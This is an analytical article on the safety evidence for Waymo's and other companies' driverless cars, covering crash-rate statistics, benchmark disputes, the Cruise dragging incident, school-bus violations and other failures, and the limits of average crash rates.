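Waymo has had so few serious crashes that two more would lower the reduction to 91%. It classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and marks the case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The "100%" reduction in Atlanta means very little, because human drivers would be expected to have only about two serious crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none.

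The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo replies that studies of emergency braking combine versions too, and that most of the miles are recent. Its fleet has grown enough that shorter periods also provide some evidence. From April to June 2026, human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes, and Waymo apparently had none. By the rule of three, that quarter alone supports a reduction of more than 60%, if no police reports are still missing.

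### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. It says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

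Waymo's cars were in at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and a passing car then hit the rider and drove away, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The count of three serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal, unless some cases are still unclassified. Drivers who average six fatal crashes over this distance would have one or none 1.7% of the time, but three or fewer 15% of the time. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the other two serious crashes were fatal.

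Six is probably also too high a benchmark, because about a fifth of the human crashes in that study happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. The record doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes, although the figures for serious crashes make it likely.

Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Its later road record fits this forecast, but Waymo ran both the simulation and the comparison.

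### Who chooses the benchmark?

Teoh and colleagues did their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, so it is a useful check on Waymo's own figures. They read reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. Those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers.

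The two sources differ most on San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's figure reflects the dense streets where its cars mostly drive and adjusts for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and counts only police-reported crashes. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and the IIHS figures give 76% fewer, based on only five Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate is well below the human benchmark in both comparisons, but a fivefold difference between benchmarks could reverse the result for a company whose cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

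Almost half of the 64 cars were also empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment and crashes with an injury both fell by 82%.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a further objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so beating it may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which compared Waymo's cars with recent models over 25 million miles and found 90% fewer bodily injury claims. No one has a mileage figure for careful drivers alone. If careful drivers had half as many serious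 crashes as the average, they would have had 29 over Waymo's distance, and Waymo's cars would still have had 90% fewer, with an interval from 70% to 98%.

Quartz (2026) mentions analysts who object that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's benchmark uses the same areas, which largely answers the objection that the comparison is unfair but does not show that the result would carry over to other roads. None of the cities has much snow, for example, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them.

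Waymo's cars can also request help from a person in a remote centre. According to the company, an independent audit found that they still count as autonomous. Regardless of that label, the crash figures measure the cars and their remote helpers together, so the record depends on having enough helpers and on their giving the right answers.

### Other companies

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The institute judged 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not calculate either company's crash rate without mileage data.

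*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared companies in San Francisco using mileage figures that California required from early driverless services. Waymo's crash rate was below that of human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise's was well above it. The samples were small, with about a million miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, but Cruise's average was still a warning sign.

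Jang compared the kinds of crash instead. This needs no mileage data, so the comparison could include every company, but it doesn't show how often any company's cars crash. A language model sorted the companies' written crash reports into types. Crashes involving a single vehicle, or a turn across another vehicle's path, made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it from behind. Excluding the company with the most crashes gave a similar ratio, but with a very wide uncertainty interval.

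### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software misclassified this as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 ft.

Pulling out of traffic is normally a sensible response to a minor crash, but in Cruise's case it caused further harm because this fallback relied on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit. Any evidence Cruise had collected beforehand had not ruled out this failure.

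California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company took its driverless cars off the road and never carried passengers in them again. After the withdrawal, it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. NHTSA later penalised Cruise because its first reports had not mentioned the dragging.

In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles without such a crash to show in advance that the rate was no higher than that. It had driven about 5 million. One such crash in 5 million miles is compatible with any rate from once in 0.9 million miles to once in 200 million, so the crash was evidence that the hazard was real, but not enough to estimate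 its rate closely.

### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing such a bus, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

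Waymo updated its software in November and in December filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after it. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has received no citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time.

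Remote workers can make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to federal investigators' preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Better detection software might not have prevented this.

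Five other vehicles passed the same bus. In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo told CBS News that human drivers in the district used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year and that its cars are better than people around school buses. Its cars may be better, but nobody has published how many stopped buses each group encountered, which is needed to compare their violation rates.

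Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could test within weeks whether an update has reduced failures in these encounters. If the cars had been failing in one of every 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 encounters without a failure would be good evidence that the update had lowered the rate. But failures are hard to detect, because a car that misreads a bus's signals will not record a violation. The reports so far have come largely from school districts.

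### Closed lanes, hand signals, floods and power cuts

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handled construction sites. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo stopped using freeways across the country. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that nobody was hurt and Waymo filed a recall but was still working on the fix. The published safety record could not have predicted this problem because it covers only surface streets.

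Waymo filed a second recall at the same time. One of its cars had been following a police officer's hand signals at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. A test in which the officer stayed visible would not have revealed the fault. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Another investigation concerns a more familiar danger, a child crossing between two vehicles. In January 2026, a girl in Santa Monica got out of a car in a queue and crossed into the path of a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph. The Waymo braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. With the response time and braking assumed in the runtime assurance example, a car at that speed needs 8.6 m to stop. If the child appeared closer than that, only a lower speed could have prevented the collision, so investigators may have to decide whether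 a careful driver would have slowed down near a school.

Some hazards affect many cars at once. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta when its cars could not handle flooding, according to a headline carried by Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. They sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service, and later gave its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help.

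A car tested alone at a dark junction would probably have passed. The failure appeared only when many cars needed the same helpers, but most statistics used to support safety claims assume that cars fail independently.

### What averages and single incidents can show

An average crash rate can stay low while a dangerous fault remains. A fault that seriously injures someone once in 100 million miles would add about three serious crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles and lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, which would still look excellent. A fault that causes a serious injury once in a billion miles would have had a 76% chance of not appearing in those miles. At the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports, the fleet would encounter it about once every five years.

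The average also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash, which includes almost all of the reported school bus and closed-lane incidents. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases, according to Infobae. This is a fair criticism of the figures as evidence about rare hazards, but it does not weaken them as evidence about ordinary crashes.

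A single incident proves that a failure can happen, and investigators can often find the cause, but it does not show how common the failure is or whether human drivers do better. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because a failure is more likely to be reported if a camera on a bus records it than if it happens on an unwatched road.

Any developer would include school buses, roadworks, police officers and floods in a list of situations to test. Only the Cruise crash involved a sequence of events that a developer might easily have overlooked. The other failures were in the details of how the cars handled these familiar situations. NHTSA says that cars with the school bus defect could slow or stop and then drive past the bus, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have counted as a pass.
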